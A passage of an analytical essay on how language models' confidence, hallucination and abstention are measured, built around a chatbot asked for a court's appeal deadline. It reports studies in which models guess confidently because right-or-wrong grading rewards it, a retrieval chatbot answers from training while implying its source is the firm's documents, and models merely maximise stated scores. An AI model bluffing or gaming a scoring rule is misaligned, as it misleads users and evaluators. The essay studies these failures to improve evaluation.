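Models also differ much more in consistency than in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to forecast share prices. They measured each model's inconsistency by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against it, which was about 100 times as large for the least consistent model as for the most consistent. Yet the models' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models tended to be more accurate, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but testing for it is a poor substitute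 for checking the answers.

### A norm of belief or a measure of quality

Calibration is perhaps the clearest standard that can apply to something that isn't a moral agent. An evaluator needs only the model's stated percentages and the right answers, and can ignore what the model believes, intends or deserves. But this also makes the standard very easy to meet. If someone puts a card marked "70%" beside each of 100 answers, and 70 of the answers are right, the cards are perfectly calibrated, but nobody would say they have well-founded beliefs.

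The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research sets out Murphy's three ways of judging a weather forecast. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's best judgement, quality is how well it matches what happened, and value is how much it helps the people who use it. Calibration is part of quality. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value, and the same is true of a chatbot's 99% confidence that Paris is in France.

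Consistency in Murphy's sense, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, is closer to honesty than calibration is. Brooks and Doswell (1996) could judge the quality of a set of weather forecasts but not whether the forecasters had reported their best judgement. With a language model, researchers can at least compare its statements with its token probabilities, its agreement across samples and its decisions.

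Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony, have treated calibration as a goal of belief itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the main objection with a coin that lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on the rest. A degree of belief of 0.001 in "heads on the first toss" is perfectly calibrated, because only one of the 1,000 claims that a particular toss lands heads is true. A degree of belief of 0.993 is badly calibrated but much closer to the truth about that toss. Defenders can reply that the goal of degrees of belief is to match frequencies, not truth, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove.

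That reply is hard to accept in the litigant's case. Someone asking about one court wants the chatbot to be confident in that court's actual deadline rather than give a figure that suits the average court. Murphy's division of the Brier score suggests a better reason to care about calibration. Calibration error is one part of inaccuracy, so anything that aims at accurate degrees of belief has a reason to reduce it, even though calibration is not the whole aim.

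The epistemic norm for a single answer is that confidence should fit the evidence. Good calibration is some evidence that a model meets this norm, but a developer can also produce calibrated figures when the model doesn't meet it. Suppose a developer finds that the answers its chatbot gives with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and adds software that changes every "95%" to "80%" before users see it. The displayed figures are now calibrated, and users are better off with them. But the chatbot's own judgement is as overconfident as before, and the displayed figures now represent that judgement less accurately.

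## What each view tells evaluators to measure

Software that lowers a chatbot's displayed confidence from 95% to 80% may satisfy an evaluator who checks calibration, but not one who wants the chatbot to report its own judgement. Evaluators can also disagree about how to test the answer "30 days" if they think different norms apply to it.

| View | How to test the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Truth norm | Ask about many deadlines and count the false answers |
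| Knowledge norm | Reword the question, change the court, and check that the chatbot abstains when it doesn't know |
| Justification norm | Check that the evidence it cites supports its answer |
| Honesty | Compare its answer with what it says when asked neutrally, as the MASK benchmark does |
| Commitment account | Challenge the answer with good and bad objections |
| No norm applies | Test the product against its specification, and make the developer fix what fails |

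The knowledge test should vary both the wording of the question and the court it asks about. A chatbot that knows this court's deadline should give the same answer however the litigant words the question, but a different answer for a court with a different deadline. A chatbot that says "30 days" for every court passes only the wording part of the test. The evaluator should also ask about courts that don't exist, because the norm forbids answering without knowledge.

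To test commitment, an evaluator can check that the chatbot withdraws "30 days" when a user pastes in the court's rule, but defends it when a user just insists on 45 days. After the chatbot withdraws "30 days", the evaluator could ask whether an appeal filed on day 20 is in time. If the chatbot still says yes, it hasn't changed its position.

Some evidence suggests that models can identify answers they ought to withdraw. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) recorded four reasoning models' answers to four sets of questions, and later let the models abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. But the commitment account also requires models to give way to good objections, which abstention doesn't measure.

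Someone who thinks no norm applies to the chatbot can still run all of these as product tests. On this view, a bad result shows that the developer needs to improve the chatbot, but the chatbot has not violated any norm.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, mark each answer right or wrong and report the percentage right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this practice helps keep models "hallucinating", or confidently stating plausible falsehoods.

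Their explanation starts with the training that teaches a model to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the text often. A small court's deadline may be more like a birthday that appears only once.

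Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. Suppose the chatbot's best guess about a deadline has a 10% chance of being right. The guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to keep the versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in a written exam because a blank page scores zero.

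In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

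Better models won't remove the problem completely, because no model could find some answers, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. But the proof counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". It therefore relies on the same assumption as right-or-wrong grading. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors.

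### Putting a price on wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do, and to tell the model how many. The evaluator first chooses a target t, the chance of being right above which the model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

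p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make that threshold equal to t, the evaluator sets the penalty at:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

A wrong answer then loses 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. If the litigant's chatbot had a 55% chance of being right, it would gain an average of 0.10 points by answering at the 50% target but lose an average of 0.80 at the 75% target. Ordinary accuracy is the case where the target is 0% and wrong answers lose no points.

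Evaluators can also change the reward to set other thresholds. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), which tests models that process images and video, gives 3 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so answering improves a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 25%. The paper's stricter rule gives 1 point and deducts 4, which raises the threshold to 80%.

In practice, the penalty L is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right answer does, both compared with "I don't know". Suppose a right answer saves the litigant a $50 call to a lawyer, and a wrong one loses an appeal worth $5,000. L is then 100, and the chatbot should answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. For a pub quiz, the confidence target could be close to zero. No single target suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the scoring rule in the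 question, which they call an "open rubric".

They tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a simple check, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The litigant's chatbot says "30 days" 55% of the time, so two independent answers would both be "30 days" only about 30% of the time. The check is a crude way of applying the knowledge norm, and it can't catch an error the model makes consistently.

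With ordinary grading, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%. But when the question stated a target of 50%, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed the same pattern. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

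### Choosing a metric is choosing a norm

Two hypothetical models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers them all and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Model B gets 63 right and 7 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 63% | 0% |
| Score at t = 0.5 | 70 − 30 = 40 | 63 − 7 = 56 | 0 |
| Score at t = 0.75 | 70 − 90 = −20 | 63 − 21 = 42 | 0 |
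| Score at t = 0.9 | 70 − 270 = −200 | 63 − 63 = 0 | 0 |
| Share of questions not answered correctly on which it guessed | 30 ÷ 30 = 100% | 7 ÷ 37 = 19% | 0% |

A does better than B on accuracy but worse in every other row. If the models agree on the 70 questions that both answer, 7 of A's other 30 answers (23%) are right. Those extra guesses therefore raise A's score above B's only when the target is below 23%.

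At a target of 75%, A scores lower than a model that never answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states that a model outscores one that never answers exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the target. A's accuracy on attempted questions is 70% and B's is 90%, so B scores zero at a target of 90%.

The truth norm forbids false assertions, so the right measure of breaches is the share of all questions that a model answers falsely, which is 30% for A and 7% for B. Accuracy is the wrong measure because it counts "I don't know" against a model, even though that answer is not a false assertion. The knowledge and justification norms also only restrict what a speaker may assert, so a speaker who never asserts anything never breaches any of the three.

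An evaluator who ranks models by accuracy applies a different norm, a duty to inform, and treats silence as no better than falsehood. Court clerks also have a duty to inform people, but a clerk who doesn't know a deadline should say so rather than invent one. The penalty score combines this duty with a rule against falsehood, and t determines their relative weight. When t is 75%, one false answer cancels out three right ones.

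The share of guesses in the table's last row is closer to the knowledge norm, because it measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. But it doesn't count how often that happens. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstains, scores 100% on this measure, although it makes fewer errors than B.

Evaluators who combine several measures still have to choose between norms when they set the weights. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index of AI models gives accuracy on its factual test a weight of 10% and avoiding such guesses a weight of 5%. Out of those 15 points, A would score 7, B about 10 and the model that always abstains 5. If the company reversed the weights, A would score 3.5, B about 11 and the model that always abstains 10.

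### What current models do when they don't know

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each correct answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. This amounts to a confidence target of 50%, because answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Its "hallucination rate" is calculated like the share of guesses in the two-model example, as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

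At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, compared with 11% for Carbon.

These figures imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon got only about 5% wrong, but was right on only about 59%. At a target of 75%, the same answers would earn Fable about 2 points out of 100 and Carbon about 45. This calculation shows how much their ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers, but it doesn't predict how the two would do in such a test, because Fable might abstain more if told about the heavier penalty.

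A low hallucination rate can be an unreliable sign of quality. In an earlier version of its ranking, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, as having the lowest rate, 1%. To get that figure, the model must have abstained or answered only partially on nearly every question it didn't get right.

A model's rate of guessing can also change much faster than its knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest increase in accuracy.

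### Right answers without support

Some chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. A law firm might load one with court rules and promise that it answers only from them. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of three such products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, where the three researchers work. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions.

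When the products answered, they were right 97 to 98% of the time. They differed mainly in how often they answered the 18 questions without support. Google's product answered them in 98.1% of trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's in 16.7%. Many of these answers were true, including 33 of the 53 from Google's product, because the underlying model had learned the facts in training. Do Rosario and colleagues still counted the true answers as violations and deducted 4 points for each, the same as for a false answer.

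This is a justification norm, since a truth norm would give those 33 answers full marks. OpenAI's product came first with 0.86 points per question, compared with 0.79 for Google's. That gap of 0.07 would have been about 0.02 if true answers had earned their point whatever their source.

An answer from training can be justified, as a reliabilist might point out, if the training covered the subject well. But the law firm promised that its chatbot's answers would come from the firm's documents. If the chatbot answers "14 days" from training, the litigant gets the right deadline but a false impression of where it came from. The firm also can't tell which of these answers are reliable by checking its documents.

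With only 18 such questions, the difference between OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's rates could easily be due to chance. Also, OpenAI's and Google's products were instructed to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not. Google's product almost never declined despite the instruction, while CustomGPT.ai's declined most often without it.

### The cost of saying "I don't know"

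CustomGPT.ai's product answered the fewest unsupported questions but came last of the three on the penalised score, largely because it abstained on 11.1% of all questions. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were abstentions when the search had already found the answer. A chatbot that retrieved a court's rule but abstained from answering would serve a litigant badly.

A model can do well on measures of reliability and still be useless. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, a small model finished training with a calibration error of only 0.005 but got no questions right.

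A chatbot that stays silent breaks no norm of assertion, but it fails at its job, because the company offers it as a source of answers. A sensible standard therefore still includes a duty to inform, which is why accuracy alone is a poor measure. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends publishing abstention rates beside accuracy, because two models that are right in 85% of their answers differ greatly if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. It also recommends separate figures for different kinds of problem, because a chatbot that rarely abstains overall might do so on nearly every question about small rural courts.

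How much harm an abstention does also depends on what the user can do next. Most litigants can ring the court, but on the last afternoon before the deadline, when the court's phone lines are closed, a litigant may have nobody else to ask. A right answer is then worth much more than silence, and a wrong one does less extra harm, because silence might also lose the appeal. Both changes reduce L, so the chatbot should require less confidence than usual before answering.

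The chatbot could also say "Probably 30 days, but file today if you can." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has only three categories (right, wrong and abstain) and no place for hedged answers like this. Scoring rules for stated probabilities can give such answers partial credit, but only if the chatbot puts a number on "probably".

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as abstaining. *Good Memory Has ECC* counts replies that run out of space or are in the wrong format as abstentions, along with explicit ones. That is reasonable for measuring how often users get an answer, but a model that runs out of space hasn't admitted ignorance. An evaluator testing the knowledge norm should count explicit abstentions separately.

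### Obeying a stated penalty

The scoring rule in an open rubric is an instruction, so a model can follow it, ignore it or react to its wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested which of these happens in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt included the target and a rule that abstaining would earn credit equal to it, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers.

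At a target of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher target should never make a model abstain less. An evaluator who looked only at the 20% and 91% figures would miss this and might conclude that the added line had made the models very careful.

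Moon also looked at individual questions. If a model follows the rule and its confidence in an answer stays the same, it can't decline a question at a target of 50% and then answer it at 90%. But the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chances of being right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

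Moon then trained one model to follow targets of 50% and 90%. At a target of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered about 1% of questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93% of them. The model had learned to abstain in response to a certain kind of prompt and made little use of the rule about probabilities.

These are small models. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the target rose, but not nearly enough at the higher targets. Stating a norm in ordinary words can also fail. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, which is the knowledge norm in plain English. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

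A future model could adjust its abstentions perfectly to every stated target and still only be maximising its score. Similarly, a student who leaves a question blank because wrong answers lose marks hasn't necessarily accepted that people shouldn't make unfounded claims. She might bluff in the next exam if wrong answers don't lose marks there.

But optimising doesn't rule out following a norm. A driver who stops at red lights only to avoid fines still obeys the traffic rules, and he has to understand them to do it. In Sellars's terms, a model that could apply any stated target, in any wording, would be doing much of what a rule of action requires. However, it would be following the evaluator's scoring rule, not a norm of assertion. The difference should show when nobody mentions a score. A model that follows the knowledge norm would still say "I don't know" when it doesn't know, while a model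 that only maximises points would have no more reason to hold back than the driver has to stop on an empty road without cameras.

An evaluator can test this by leaving out the scoring rule, as Do Rosario and colleagues did. The results show what the product does by default, whatever the cause. Kalai and colleagues accept that such tests are closer to ordinary use, because users rarely state a threshold. The litigant asked for the deadline without telling the chatbot that a wrong answer could lose the appeal. The chatbot ought to need more confidence to answer that question than to answer one in a pub quiz. An open rubric can't test whether it does, because the rubric already states the penalty for an error.
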